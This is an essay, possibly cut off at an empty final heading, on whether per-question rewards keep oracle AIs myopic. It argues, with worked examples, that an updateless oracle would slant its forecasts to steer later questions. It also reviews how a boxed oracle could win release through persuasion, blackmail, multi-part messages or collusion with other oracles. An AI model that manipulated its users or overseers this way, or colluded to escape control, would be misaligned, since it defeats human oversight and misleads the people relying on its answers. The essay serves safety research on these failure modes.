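# Per-question rewards for oracles that choose their policy before knowing which question they face

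## Oracles, episodes and rewards meant for one question only

In the AI safety literature, an oracle is an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions, so any further effects come from people acting on its answers. Such a system looks easier to control than one that can send emails and move money. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, examined ways of controlling an oracle and found considerable difficulties even with this narrow design.

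One common proposal for making an oracle safe is to reward it for each question separately, so that it gains nothing by influencing later questions. This may fail if the oracle chooses its whole plan of answers before it considers which question it faces. Explaining why requires some decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and the details of the reward scheme.

### How an answer gives influence

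In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume a perfectly boxed AI, with one output channel and no other way to affect the world. The oracle is still dangerous because people read its output. If it knew enough, it could persuade its controllers to give it more control, for example through feigned benevolence or blackmail. It could also give answers that look harmless but set off events that lead to its release. Armstrong and O'Rourke mention informal role-plays in which the person playing the oracle persuaded the person playing its supervisor to release it surprisingly often. Games between humans are weak evidence about machines, but they do suggest that conversation alone can sway someone whose job is to refuse.

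An oracle can also influence events without plotting to. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, imagine a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy when it forecasts a rise and sell when it forecasts a fall, so prices move as forecast either way. An oracle rewarded for accuracy therefore has some influence over which outcome occurs.

In a small experiment, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a simple neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Each company earns a fixed amount if nobody sees the forecast, and 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast if the public sees it. If a company would earn 6 without a published forecast, publishing a forecast of 6 makes it earn 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the forecast is wrong. A published forecast of 10.5 is exactly right, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5, but only because the oracle published it. An oracle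 rewarded for accuracy on published forecasts would have reason to predict 10.5.

In their safety analysis, Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that at least one of the oracle's possible outputs leads to its release, and that release brings the highest possible reward. They make this worst-case assumption instead of estimating how persuasive a future system might be. Under it, a reward-maximising oracle picks such an output whatever the question.

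### One question, one reward

The designers try to shape the oracle's incentives so that it cares only about the current episode, which consists of one question, its answer and the reward for that answer. Armstrong's forum post *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, lists four conditions: the oracle runs for a single episode, gets its reward by the end of it, receives no further questions before then, and is motivated only to do its best on that episode. Designers can enforce the first three by controlling when they ask questions and give the reward, but this doesn't guarantee the fourth, which depends on the oracle's motives.

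Armstrong and O'Rourke apply the idea to two designs. The low-bandwidth oracle must choose its answer from a short list that the designers believe to be safe. They call episodic reward crucial for this design, because an oracle with a stake in many questions could send a dangerous message in parts, each harmless when read alone. They compare this to a problem that arises with several oracles. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits and have a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes 10 bits to answer. They might ask one oracle for the first half and a second oracle for the rest. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before they run the second oracle. But if they can check nothing until both halves are in, each oracle can supply half of a message that gets both released, and both benefit.

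The counterfactual oracle may say anything at any length, but it earns reward only when nobody reads what it said. With some small probability the designers hide the answer (Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure), and an automatic system waits to see what happens and scores the prediction. In every other case the oracle shuts down with zero reward, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

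$$R = I_E \, S(F, o),$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it does not, $F$ is the quantity in question, $o$ is the oracle's answer, and $S$ is a scoring rule under which the oracle does best by stating its honest expectation. Manipulating readers earns nothing within the episode, since in every case that pays there are no readers. The words "within the episode" carry a good deal of weight here, because the people who read today's answer also write tomorrow's question.

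The myopic answer is the one that does best on the present question, ignoring other episodes. Rubi and Johannes describe what an oracle might do if its objective also covered other episodes. An oracle that maximised its total accuracy over all its predictions would steer people towards a rapid stream of easy questions. One that minimised its total error would try to stop the questions altogether. Either would give a worse answer now to bring this about.

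### "We hand the Oracle its utility"

In the comments under *Oracle paper*, the forum post that announced the two designs, one reader described a way for the counterfactual oracle to escape. It could answer every question with K, a message that gets it released. However frequent the erasures, the user would eventually read K, and the oracle would collect its maximal reward. The reader asked whether the paper was assuming an oracle incapable of long-term planning.

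Armstrong replied that the reward is episodic, so an oracle that maximises it gives no weight to the long term, and that the episode ends before the user reads K. The reader asked why that was reasonable, adding, "Aren't you just assuming that the AI will play nice?" Armstrong answered that the assumption concerns the reward function, which designers can define as they like. "We hand the Oracle its utility," he wrote, so in theory they can make it episodic, and they can train the oracle episodically if it needs training.

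This is a good reply to the objection about long-term planning. However skilled a planner is, it plans towards whatever its utility function rewards, so if the function gives no credit for later episodes, foresight alone gives it no reason to sacrifice the present one. But the reply assumes that training would instil the utility function the designers intended, and Rubi and Johannes doubt that anyone can yet guarantee or test this. It also assumes that an oracle with an episodic utility function will give myopic answers whatever its method of choosing. That second assumption can fail even if the oracle has exactly the utility function the designers intended, because of the word "this" in "reward for this question".

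### Rewards that say "my"

Suppose twenty people queue at a pay desk, each with a numbered ticket. One of them thinks "I want to be paid", and another thinks "the holder of ticket 12 should be paid". If the first person holds ticket 12, both want the same payment. If the person with ticket 13 had the same two thoughts, "I want to be paid" would be about the payment for ticket 13, while the other thought would still be about the payment for ticket 12. Someone who has not yet looked at their ticket can therefore tell which payment the second thought is about, but not the first.

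Philosophers call words such as "I", "here" and "now" indexicals, because what they refer to depends on who says them, where and when. An indexical reward is likewise one identified by the oracle's own position ("my reward in this episode"), whereas "the reward in episode 12" refers to the same reward from every position. The episodic remedy uses an indexical reward. The designers write one function for all the episodes, and it refers to a different reward in each. An important and disputed question is what "my reward" can mean to an oracle that has not yet taken account of which episode it is in.

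### Choosing an act or choosing a policy

Ordinary choice is updateful, meaning that the agent picks the act that scores best given everything it has observed. An updateless agent instead chooses the policy that scores best by its prior, and follows that policy whatever it later observes. A policy is a rule that assigns an answer to every question the oracle might receive, so an oracle that might face either of two questions, with two permitted answers to each, has four policies to choose from. The prior is the set of probabilities the oracle starts from, before it learns which episode it is in or what the question is.

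Causal decision theory, one of the two standard theories of updateful choice, tells an agent to choose the act with the best expected effects and to treat everything the act does not cause as fixed. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A causal agent playing against an exact copy of itself betrays, because its choice has no effect on the copy's.

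Evidential decision theory tells an agent to choose the act it would most prefer to learn it had chosen. An evidential agent in the same game expects the copy to make the same choice it does, so it cooperates.

Wei Dai introduced updateless decision theory in the forum post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). GreaterWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines the best agent as the one whose policy has the highest expected utility by its prior beliefs. Like evidential decision theory, the theory counts whatever is correlated with a choice, not only what the choice causes.

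Written side by side, with $U$ for utility, $a$ for an act, $o$ for what the agent has observed and $\pi$ for a policy, the three rules are:

$$\text{causal: } \arg\max_a E[U \mid do(a), o] \qquad \text{evidential: } \arg\max_a E[U \mid a, o] \qquad \text{updateless: } \arg\max_\pi E[U \mid \pi]$$

The $do$ marks an act treated as an intervention from outside, which cuts its links to earlier causes. In the updateless rule, the observation $o$ no longer appears to the right of the bar, but it still enters through the policy, which is a function of observations. In *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, McAllister (2011) explains that the algorithm first computes the expected utility of every possible mapping from inputs to outputs and keeps the best one. This calculation doesn't depend on any input. When an input arrives, the algorithm only looks up the output.

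The agent ranks whole policies rather than single acts, which can change what it chooses. In an example on GreaterWrong, an agent sees the result of a coin toss and chooses between $10 and $20, but gets nothing if a simulation of it that saw the other side chooses differently. An agent that uses the prior to pick each act separately can settle for $10 if it expects its counterpart to do so, while an agent that picks a whole policy takes $20 whichever side it sees.

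An updateless agent can still respond to evidence, as Dai's own example shows. An urn holds five red and five white balls, and as each ball comes out the agent must give the probability that it is red, for a score that rewards accurate probabilities. The policy with the highest expected score under the prior gives 1/2 for the first ball, 4/9 for the second if the first was red, and so on, which are the same probabilities an agent that updated on each draw would give. Choosing a policy by the prior and updating on each draw agree here because what the agent says after one history of draws doesn't affect its score after another. They can differ when the payoff in one situation depends on what the agent would do in a different one.

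### Paying for a coin that landed the other way

Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) gives the standard case of this. Omega, a perfectly honest being that can predict people's choices, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, Omega has explained all this, and it is asking for the money. You will never meet it again.

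Someone who updates reasons that the coin is tails, so that paying costs $100 and brings in nothing. Causal and evidential theory both say to refuse. Seen from before the toss, a policy of refusing is worth $0 and a policy of paying is worth

$$0.5 \times (-\$100) + 0.5 \times \$10{,}000 = \$4{,}950.$$

The updateless agent pays even though it knows the coin landed tails. It ranks the policies without using that knowledge, so the heads branch still gets half the weight.

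GreaterWrong adds that a causal or evidential agent would agree to pay if someone asked it early enough (for the causal agent, before Omega has scanned it to make the prediction). Such an agent would refuse in the moment, and if it can foresee this, it has an incentive to modify itself so that it sticks to its earlier choice. This is one reason to think updateless AIs might come about even if nobody sets out to build them. However, an agent that gives some probability to being the simulated copy inside Omega's prediction may pay without being updateless.

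Whether paying is rational remains contested. *On Functional Decision Theory*, which criticises a close relative of Dai's theory, discusses a similar dispute about two transparent boxes. One contains $1,000, and the other contains $1 million if a predictor foresaw that you would take only that box. The paper argues that taking both is rational because together they always contain $1,000 more than the second box alone. It concedes that most people who take both leave with $1,000, while almost everyone who takes only one leaves with $1 million. Yudkowsky and Soares, who defend functional decision theory, judge a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agent who has it, and by that measure taking one box is better.

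A commenter under Nesov's post raised a different worry, that there might equally be a being that pays $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega. If the prior gives probability $p$ to meeting that being and $1-p$ to meeting Omega, paying Omega is the better policy only if $4{,}950(1-p) > 10{,}000p$, which means $p$ is below about 0.33. An updateless agent chooses its policy using the prior's probabilities, and later observations don't correct them.

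An oracle that has just read its question is in much the same position as the person looking at the fallen coin. It knows which episode it is in, so on the updateful reading of "reward for this question only", the rewards of other episodes don't count for it. Rubi and Johannes warn that "An acausal decision theory can negate the benefits of myopia", by which they mean a theory that also counts connections between choices that do not run through cause and effect. An updateless oracle ranks its policies by a prior that doesn't specify which question it faces, so reward may add up over all the questions. It is therefore unclear whether a reward for this question only remains one when the oracle is updateless.

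## How choosing a policy from the prior adds up reward across questions

Writing out an updateless oracle's decision in full helps show what it does with a reward meant for one question. The forum post *SUDT* presents a simplified version of updateless decision theory. In addition to the prior and the policies, it uses a function that maps each possible world and policy to an outcome, and another that gives each outcome a utility.

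The utility function is the difficult part for an oracle because it has to give each outcome a single number, and a world in which the oracle answers ten questions contains ten rewards. Once the oracle takes account of being in episode 4, "my reward" refers to that episode's reward. Before that, it could refer to any of the ten. The usual way to handle this uncertainty is to take the expected value over the episodes, which includes every episode's reward.

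### From one reward to the average

Fix the number of episodes at $N$, the same in every possible world, and let $R_i$ be the reward in episode $i$. An updateful oracle that has read question $q$ in episode $i$ gives each possible answer $a$ the value

$$V_{\text{now}}(a) = E[R_i \mid q, a].$$

Only $R_i$ appears because the oracle's answers to other questions are treated as fixed. A causal oracle reasons this way, but an evidential oracle may not.

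An updateless oracle has to value a whole policy $\pi$ before it takes account of its position. Let $I$ stand for the number of the episode that is "mine". The value of the policy is then the expected value of $R_I$, which splits into cases:

$$V_{\text{prior}}(\pi) = E[R_I \mid \pi] = \sum_{i=1}^{N} P(I=i)\, E[R_i \mid \pi, I=i].$$

If all $N$ episodes take place whichever one counts as mine, then learning that mine is episode 4 gives no information about how well episode 4 goes, and the condition $I=i$ can drop out of the expectation. Write $r_i(\pi)$ for the expected reward in episode $i$ when the oracle follows $\pi$ throughout. If the prior also gives every episode the same probability, $1/N$, the result is

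$$V_{\text{prior}}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} P(I=i)\, r_i(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i(\pi).$$

This is the average reward over all episodes. Since $N$ is fixed, dividing by it doesn't change the order of the policies, so the policy with the highest average also has the highest total. (Whether equal probabilities are justified, and what happens when the number of episodes can vary, depends on what "my reward" means.)

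The utility function still counts only the oracle's own reward, and may be exactly the one its designers intended. The other episodes matter to the oracle because, under the prior, each of them might be its own. Wei Dai reaches a similar conclusion in a comment under *SUDT*, where he calls his theory "incompatible with selfishness". He writes that if someone copies an updateless agent, both copies give copy 1 the same weight relative to copy 2, whereas each copy of a typical selfish human would care more about itself.

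Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, contains a close formal parallel. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019), in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem*, consider tasks that never end. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later, and at $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts. Let $v^\gamma_\pi(s)$ be the discounted value of following policy $\pi$ from state $s$, let $d_\pi(s)$ be the share of time the policy spends in that state over the long run, and let $\bar r(\pi)$ be its average reward per step. Then, for every such $\gamma$,

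$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s d_\pi(s)\, v^\gamma_\pi(s) = \bar r(\pi).$$

If the starting state follows the distribution $d_\pi$, so does every later state. Each step therefore brings $\bar r$ on average, and the expected discounted sum is $\bar r(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots) = \bar r/(1-\gamma)$. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the same for every policy, so discounting doesn't change their ranking. Even an agent that cares only about the present step ranks policies by their average reward over the whole task, provided it scores each policy across all the states the policy visits.

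Naik and colleagues warn that a short-sighted learning algorithm doesn't necessarily maximise average reward. Common algorithms pick the best-looking action in each state separately, so the discount factor can change which action they choose. In their example, an agent chooses between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 2 after five steps. The algorithm takes the 1 if the discount factor is small and waits for the 2 if it is large enough. An oracle that picks answers question by question differs from one that ranks policies from the prior in much the same way. The parallel isn't exact, because in the endless task the weights $d_\pi$ depend on the policy, which affects which states come up, while $N$ fixed episodes keep the same weights whatever the oracle does.

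### Ten questions and a slanted answer

Suppose a company asks an oracle to forecast its sales at the start of each of ten months, and rewards each forecast with an accuracy score between 0 and 1. The oracle can give a plain answer, which is its honest best estimate and scores 0.6 on average. It can also give a slanted answer, which moves the forecast towards a figure that leads managers to adopt a steadier plan. The slanted answer scores 0.1 less, but the steadier plan raises the next month's score by 0.3 because it makes that month's sales easier to forecast.

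| Policy | Question 1 | Questions 2–9, each | Question 10 | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain on all ten | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| Slanted on all ten | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 7.7 | 0.77 |
| Slanted on 1 to 9, plain on 10 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 7.8 | 0.78 |

An oracle that evaluates its answers one question at a time always gives the plain answer. When it reaches question 5, the managers have already reacted to its answer to question 4, so a plain answer will score either 0.6 or 0.9. In both cases a slanted answer would score 0.1 less. The same holds for every question, and the oracle ends up with a total of 6.0.

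An oracle that ranks policies by the prior slants its first nine answers. Each slanted answer lowers its own score by 0.1 and raises the next score, a month later, by 0.3, so it adds 0.2 to the total. Slanting the tenth answer would only lose 0.1. The highest total any policy can reach is therefore 7.8. In general, if slanting an answer lowers its own score by $c$ and raises the next by $g$, slanting every answer but the last of $N$ raises the total by $(N-1)(g-c)$. The total rises whenever $g > c$, and even a small difference adds up over many questions.

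Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only when nobody reads its answer, has the same problem. Suppose the designers hide each answer with probability $\varepsilon$, independently each month. A slanted answer lowers reward by 0.1 only if they hide it, so the expected loss is $0.1\varepsilon$. It raises the next score by 0.3 only if the managers read it, and the next score counts only if the designers hide the next answer, so the expected gain is $0.3\,\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$. Slanting therefore raises expected total reward whenever $0.3(1-\varepsilon) > 0.1$, or $\varepsilon$ is below two thirds. In this design $\varepsilon$ is meant to be small, since nobody can use a hidden answer. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a slanted answer has an expected loss of 0.001 and an expected gain of about 0.003.

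Rubi and Johannes write, without the arithmetic, that a counterfactual oracle that has a good model of the real world and cares about its total score benefits from distorting its predictions so that people give it questions it prefers. Their oracle's objective covers many predictions, but the derivation above shows that an updateless oracle has the same incentive even when its objective covers only one.

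### Telling the oracle which question it faces

Printing the question number at the top of each question would not solve the problem. The oracle would then know that it is in episode 7 and that only the seventh score is its own, but it would already have chosen its policy to maximize expected reward summed across all the questions.

For an updateful oracle this is correct. An updateless oracle also reads the question number, but McAllister's procedure ranks the policies before it uses any input, so the number doesn't affect the ranking. On question 7, the oracle gives the slanted answer its chosen policy prescribes. It knows which question it faces, just as the person in counterfactual mugging knows that the coin landed tails.

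Knowing the question's number does change the result, but in the wrong direction. If the ten questions looked alike, the oracle could only give plain answers every time, for a total reward of 6.0, or slanted answers every time, for 7.7. (A policy that picks at random would earn an amount in between.) With numbered questions, it has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ policies to choose from, including one that earns 7.8 by slanting every answer except the last.

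### When the sum separates

According to the derivation, an updateless oracle maximises total reward. This is worrying only if the answers that maximise the total differ from those that maximise each reward separately, and in an important class of cases they are the same.

Suppose that the reward in episode $i$ depends only on the question and on the answer given in that episode. Write $\rho_i(q, a)$ for its expected value. Suppose also that the probability of receiving question $q$ in episode $i$, written $P(Q_i = q)$, is the same whatever policy the oracle follows, and that the oracle can combine any answer to one question with any answer to another. Put $w_i$ for $P(I=i)$. The prior value then becomes

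$$V_{\text{prior}}(\pi) = \sum_q \left[\, \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\, P(Q_i = q)\, \rho_i(q, \pi(q)) \right].$$

Each bracket depends on the policy only through the answer to that bracket's question, so the oracle can maximise the whole sum by maximising each bracket separately. By Bayes' rule, $w_i\,P(Q_i = q)$ is proportional to the probability of being in episode $i$ given that the question is $q$. The answer that maximises the bracket for $q$ is therefore the one with the highest expected reward in the present episode, given $q$. This is the myopic answer, which an updateful oracle would also give.

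If each question can occur in only one episode, any positive weights give the same policy, because multiplying a bracket by a positive number doesn't change which answer is best in it. In Dai's urn, which is such a case, an agent that chose its policy in advance announced the same probabilities as one that updated on each ball. In the sales example, if a slanted answer still lowered the reward by 0.1 but had no effect on the next month, ten slanted answers would total 5.0 and ten plain ones 6.0, so the updateless oracle would answer plainly throughout.

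Abram Demski's *Defining Myopia* (2019) distinguishes "episodic" from "myopic", which he had earlier treated as the same idea. In an episodic setting, what happens in one episode makes no difference to the others, so no agent benefits from strategies that span episodes. A myopic system doesn't use such strategies even when they would help. For an updateless oracle with an indexical reward, safety across questions depends on the world being episodic in Demski's sense, which calling each question an episode doesn't ensure.

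In the comments, one reader asked for an objective that depends only on the system's output and disregards the output's consequences, which is stricter than valuing only the next reward. Demski worried that any goal about the world can be rewritten as a goal about outputs, by scoring each output with the expected value of its effects. Even with that problem solved, the separation needs all three of the conditions above. If designers mark an oracle's answers against a key they wrote in advance, each reward depends only on the question and the answer. But if today's answer affects which question people ask tomorrow, the oracle can still gain by steering them towards questions it finds easy, and the 0.3 in the example could come from that steering.

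### What links one question's reward to another's answer

The most obvious link is the one in the example, where people act on an answer and so change a later question or its difficulty. This link seems hard to remove from any useful oracle, since people consult an oracle in order to act on its answers.

If the oracle receives a second question before the first has resolved, its second answer may also help make its first forecast come true. Rubi and Johannes think manipulation across questions is especially likely in this case. Armstrong's condition that the oracle receive no further questions until it has its reward prevents this, but an answer can still influence later questions.

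Shared resources break the separation between questions even when the oracle's answers don't influence people. Suppose two questions share three hours of computing time. The first scores 0.60 with one hour and 0.65 with two, while the second scores 0.40 with one hour and 0.60 with two. An oracle that considers only the first question spends two hours on it, and the pair scores 1.05. An oracle that ranks policies leaves two hours for the second question, and the pair scores 1.20. This departure from the myopic answer is harmless, and most designers would welcome it. A limit on the policy's complexity has a similar effect. If the oracle can't store the best answer to every question, it must give up accuracy on some of them, and, as Naik and colleagues note about states in general, the weights then determine which ones it prioritizes.

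A predictor or simulation can link two answers that have no ordinary causal connection. In the coin example on GreaterWrong, the agent who sees heads gets nothing unless a simulation of it that saw tails made the same choice, so the payoff after heads depends on the policy for tails. Something similar could happen by accident in testing if the designers run a copy of the oracle on question 7 in advance and use its answer to decide how much data the oracle may consult for question 3. The score on question 3 then depends on the policy's answer to question 7, even though the real question 7 comes later.

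An oracle may meet the same question several times without being able to tell the occasions apart. Game theorists call a set of decision points that a player can't distinguish an information set, and they say that a player has imperfect recall if it forgets things it once knew, such as whether it has been at this point before. Repetition does no harm if the rewards separate, so that each depends on only one answer. If the rewards interact, the value of a policy is no longer a plain sum. Suppose two identical questions each pay 1 if the two answers differ. A policy that always gives the same answer earns nothing, while a policy that answers "yes" with probability $p$ earns $2p(1-p)$ per question on average, which is highest at $p = 1/2$. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) makes the general point that when a player can meet one information set more than once, expected utility contains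 higher powers of the probabilities in the policy, and the best policy may have to randomise. Finding that policy can be very hard. Even deciding whether some policy reaches a given value or all of them fall short by a fixed margin is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. The derivation therefore gives the quantity an updateless oracle tries to maximise, but a real oracle may find only a rough approximation to the best policy.

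*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) calls a strategy ex ante optimal if it ranks highest by the prior, meaning that it maximises expected utility at the outset. It contrasts this with equilibria, in which the player has no wish to change its action at any information set. It proves that one type of equilibrium, based on causal decision theory, is exactly the set of strategies that pass the standard first-order test for a maximum. The best strategy always passes this test, but worse ones can pass too. On GreaterWrong's coin, taking $10 on both sides passes, because changing the choice on one side alone brings nothing.

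The player in such a game would treat the ten sales forecasts differently, because it wants the same total payoff at every decision. At question 5, slanting its answer would lose it 0.1 and gain it 0.3 later, so it would slant the answer without any updateless reasoning. An oracle with an indexical reward values the total only from the prior. Once it learns which question it faces, it values only that question's score out of the ten.

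### Who pays for the slanted answers

Question 1's reward falls from 0.6 under the plain policy to 0.5 under the best one, and no earlier answer can make up for the loss. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much weight question 1 carries.

Demski describes an objective by how much weight each decision gives each reward. These weights can be laid out in a table with a row for every decision and a column for every reward. Under what he calls absolute myopia, each decision puts all its weight on its own reward, so every row is different. An ordinary goal uses the same weights for every decision. Updateless choice with equal probabilities replaces the ten different rows of an absolutely myopic table with ten identical rows, which give each reward a weight of one tenth.

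He also describes myopia as refusing certain Pareto improvements, meaning changes that raise the reward in some episode and lower it in none. He writes that an agent that takes all of them must behave as though it had one fixed set of weights. This is because, if the oracle may choose among policies at random, the combinations of expected rewards it can reach form a convex set, which contains the line segment between any two of its points. Any point in such a set with no Pareto improvement available maximises some weighted sum of the rewards.

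Myopic oracles can miss a Pareto improvement. Suppose ten copies of the oracle answer the ten questions at the same time, arranged in a ring so that a slanted answer from each copy adds 0.3 to the next copy's score, and the tenth copy's answer helps the first. Each copy scores 0.6 if all answer plainly and 0.8 if all slant. But this is a ten-player prisoner's dilemma: each copy would score 0.1 higher by answering plainly while the others slant, so ten myopic copies stay at 0.6.

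The account gives a different result when the questions are in a line, as in the sales example, because no policy there is a Pareto improvement on ten plain answers. In any policy that slants, the earliest slanted answer follows a plain one or comes first, so it scores 0.5 where a plain answer would score 0.6. The myopic oracle therefore passes up no Pareto improvement in the line, and its policy must be optimal under some fixed set of weights.

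Slanting the answer to question $i$ is worthwhile if $0.3\,w_{i+1} > 0.1\,w_i$, that is, if the next question has more than a third of the weight of the present one. Equal weights satisfy this, and so do weights that halve from each question to the next. Ten plain answers are best only if the weight falls by more than two thirds at every step. The case for slanted answers in the line therefore depends on the prior giving later episodes a reasonable share of the probability. In the ring, any weights would call for at least one slanted answer, because the weights can't keep falling all the way round.

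Designers who want an oracle to care only about the current question need the weight to shift from one question to the next, which no single set of weights can do. Demski's *Partial Agency* classes updateful choice as "partial agency", because the agent leaves some ways of getting what it wants unused, and updateless choice as "full agency". He thinks partial agency is sometimes what we should ask for, as with a predictor that shouldn't manipulate the events it predicts. In one of his examples, a network takes a small loss on one prediction to make the next much easier, as the oracle does when it gives the slanted answer. He says a system stays myopic only if its separate decisions aren't coordinated, so it can't use a decision theory that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise its many short-sighted goals would merge into one ordinary goal, which for the sales oracle is the total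 score over ten months.

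## Which premise does the work: not knowing the episode, reasoning like one's copies, or refusing to update

An oracle that updates on everything it sees can still give up reward in one episode for the sake of another, either because it does not know which episode it is in or because it expects its counterparts in other episodes to reason as it does. A remedy for updateless choice therefore won't necessarily prevent this. Xu and Hubinger's *Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates both cases, and updateless choice, with small games.

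### A deal with one's predecessor

In the basic game, an agent can press a button or not. Pressing gives a reward of +1 in the current episode and −10 in the next. A myopic agent presses because it doesn't care about the next episode. Xu and Hubinger treat not pressing as a stand-in for deception, since a deceptive system also gives up reward now for more later. They therefore want agents that reliably press.

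Superrationality means cooperating because agents who reason alike will probably choose alike. An agent that presses can expect that its predecessor pressed too and left it with the −10, and one that refrains can expect that its predecessor refrained. Xu and Hubinger put the value of refraining at +9, which is correct as a difference between rewards. Each agent after the first receives 1 − 10 = −9 if every agent presses and 0 if none does. The agent in the first episode loses 1 by refraining, since it has no predecessor.

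They add that even agents that never sacrifice utility now for utility later might "accept this reasoning and press the button". This must be a slip for "not press", because the deal is to leave the button alone, and they end the previous paragraph by stating that not pressing gives the +9.

A loose resemblance between the agents is enough to make refraining better, because the penalty is ten times the prize. Let $s$ be the probability that the predecessor pressed given that this agent presses, minus the probability that the predecessor pressed given that this agent refrains. Pressing changes the agent's expected reward by $1 - 10s$, so refraining is better whenever $s$ is above 0.1.

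This reasoning works even if the agent knows its episode number, but not if it knows what its predecessor did. Once the agent has seen whether the −10 arrived, its own choice is no longer evidence about that, so an evidential agent presses, as a causal agent would.

### A penalty that might be one's own

In another version, pressing still brings +1 at once, but the −10 falls on every episode after the thousandth. If an agent is unsure which episode it is in and gives probability $q$ to being past the thousandth, pressing is worth $1 - 10q$, which is negative when $q$ is above 10%, the threshold Xu and Hubinger state. This assumes that an agent that presses after episode 1,000 suffers the penalty itself. An agent that spreads its probability evenly over $N$ episodes stops pressing once $N$ reaches 1,112.

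This agent is selfish and causal, and it has updated on everything it has observed. If someone tells it the episode number, it presses in episode 1,000 and refrains in episode 1,001, where pressing would immediately reduce its reward by 10. Not knowing the number makes it cautious about its own reward, and the benefit to other episodes is a side effect.

This is why the game had to change. In the original, the −10 always applies to the episode after the presser's own, so a causal agent that doesn't know which episode it is in still presses. Similarly, a slanted answer from the sales oracle lowers its own episode's reward by 0.1 and helps only the next episode. If the oracle can't read the question number but reasons causally, it still answers plainly every time.

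An agent that ranks policies from the prior could stop pressing much sooner. If each press adds −10 to every late episode, one press changes total reward by $1 - 10(N - 1{,}000)$. This is negative if even one episode follows the thousandth, and at that point an agent that is only uncertain about which episode it is in would set $q$ at about 0.1%.

Xu and Hubinger add a prisoner's dilemma in which uncertainty alone produces cooperation. Both players get 1 if both cooperate and −1 if both betray. If only one betrays, that player gets 2 and the other gets −1. With probability one half, the game swaps their actions, so each gets the other's reward. Each player's expected reward after a lone betrayal is therefore (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. Cooperating yields 1 rather than 0.5 if the other player cooperates, and 0.5 rather than −1 if the other betrays, so even selfish players cooperate.

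They compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules for a society without knowing their own place in it. Each player ends up maximising the average of the two rewards, just as an updateless oracle maximises the average over its episodes. But these players really don't know whose reward they will get. If a referee told them beforehand that no swap would happen, betrayal would again be the better choice, whereas telling an updateless oracle its question number doesn't make it return to the plain answer.

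### STOP and DEFERENCE

The version modelled on counterfactual mugging has two buttons. STOP gives the agent +1 and ends the environment. DEFERENCE gives the agent -1 and the agent in the previous episode +10. An agent that finds itself running would get 2 more by stopping. However, its predecessor may have simulated it to decide whether to let it run, and the agent can't rule out that it is that simulation. Deferring might then be what allows it to exist. Xu and Hubinger note that the predecessor may be able to work out what its successor would do without simulating it.

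These sums are less complete than those in Nesov's original, where the person who risks the $100 is also the one who gets the $10,000. Here the +10 goes to the predecessor, and the game assigns no value to existing. An agent that runs and defers gets −1, which is worse than never running if never running counts as 0. The argument works only if the agent values existing for its own sake or has a successor that will defer in its turn. With such a successor, deferring yields −1 + 10 = +9 and stopping yields +1.

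An updateless agent doesn't need to be unsure which episode it is in or to reason like its copies. If two episodes both occur and have equal weights, a policy of deferring is worth (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5 and a policy of stopping is worth (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5. The agent therefore defers even if it is certain that it is not a simulation.

### Ten questions, three oracles

The sales example distinguishes the decision theories more clearly. Suppose a causal, an evidential and an updateless oracle each get the same ten questions and can read the question number. A slanted answer still lowers the current score by 0.1 and raises the next one by 0.3.

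As before, the causal oracle always answers plainly. With equal weights on the ten questions, the updateless oracle slants every answer except the last.

Slanting lowers the evidential oracle's present score by 0.1 but may also be evidence that the previous answer was slanted, which would be good news. The oracle slants if doing so raises by more than a third the probability that the previous answer was slanted. At question 1 there is no previous answer, so it answers plainly. If it can look up the previous answer, its own choice gives it no new evidence, and it answers plainly throughout. If it can't, and takes the previous answer to match its own, it slants from question 2 through question 10, even though slanting at question 10 helps nobody.

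| Oracle (knows its question number) | Question 1 | Questions 2–9 | Question 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | plain | plain | plain | 6.0 |
| Evidential, previous answer known | plain | plain | plain | 6.0 |
| Evidential, previous answer unknown and expected to match | plain | slanted | slanted | 7.5 |
| Updateless, equal weights | slanted | slanted | plain | 7.8 |

The total of 7.5 can fall back to 6.0 if the oracle reasons about its counterparts at earlier questions. At question 2, it may work out that its counterpart at question 1 had nothing to gain from slanting and must have answered plainly. It then has no reason to slant either, and at question 3 it can work that out in turn. Repeated through question 10, this reasoning makes every answer plain. The updateless policy avoids this because it doesn't depend on what a predecessor did. It slants question 1 because, under the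 prior, it might have faced question 2 instead.

A test could use an oracle that knows it faces the first question of a series. If it slants its answer anyway, superrational dealing with predecessors can't explain the slant. Updateless choice can, but so can an ordinary long-term goal, which would produce the same ten answers.

### Making the decision theory worse on purpose

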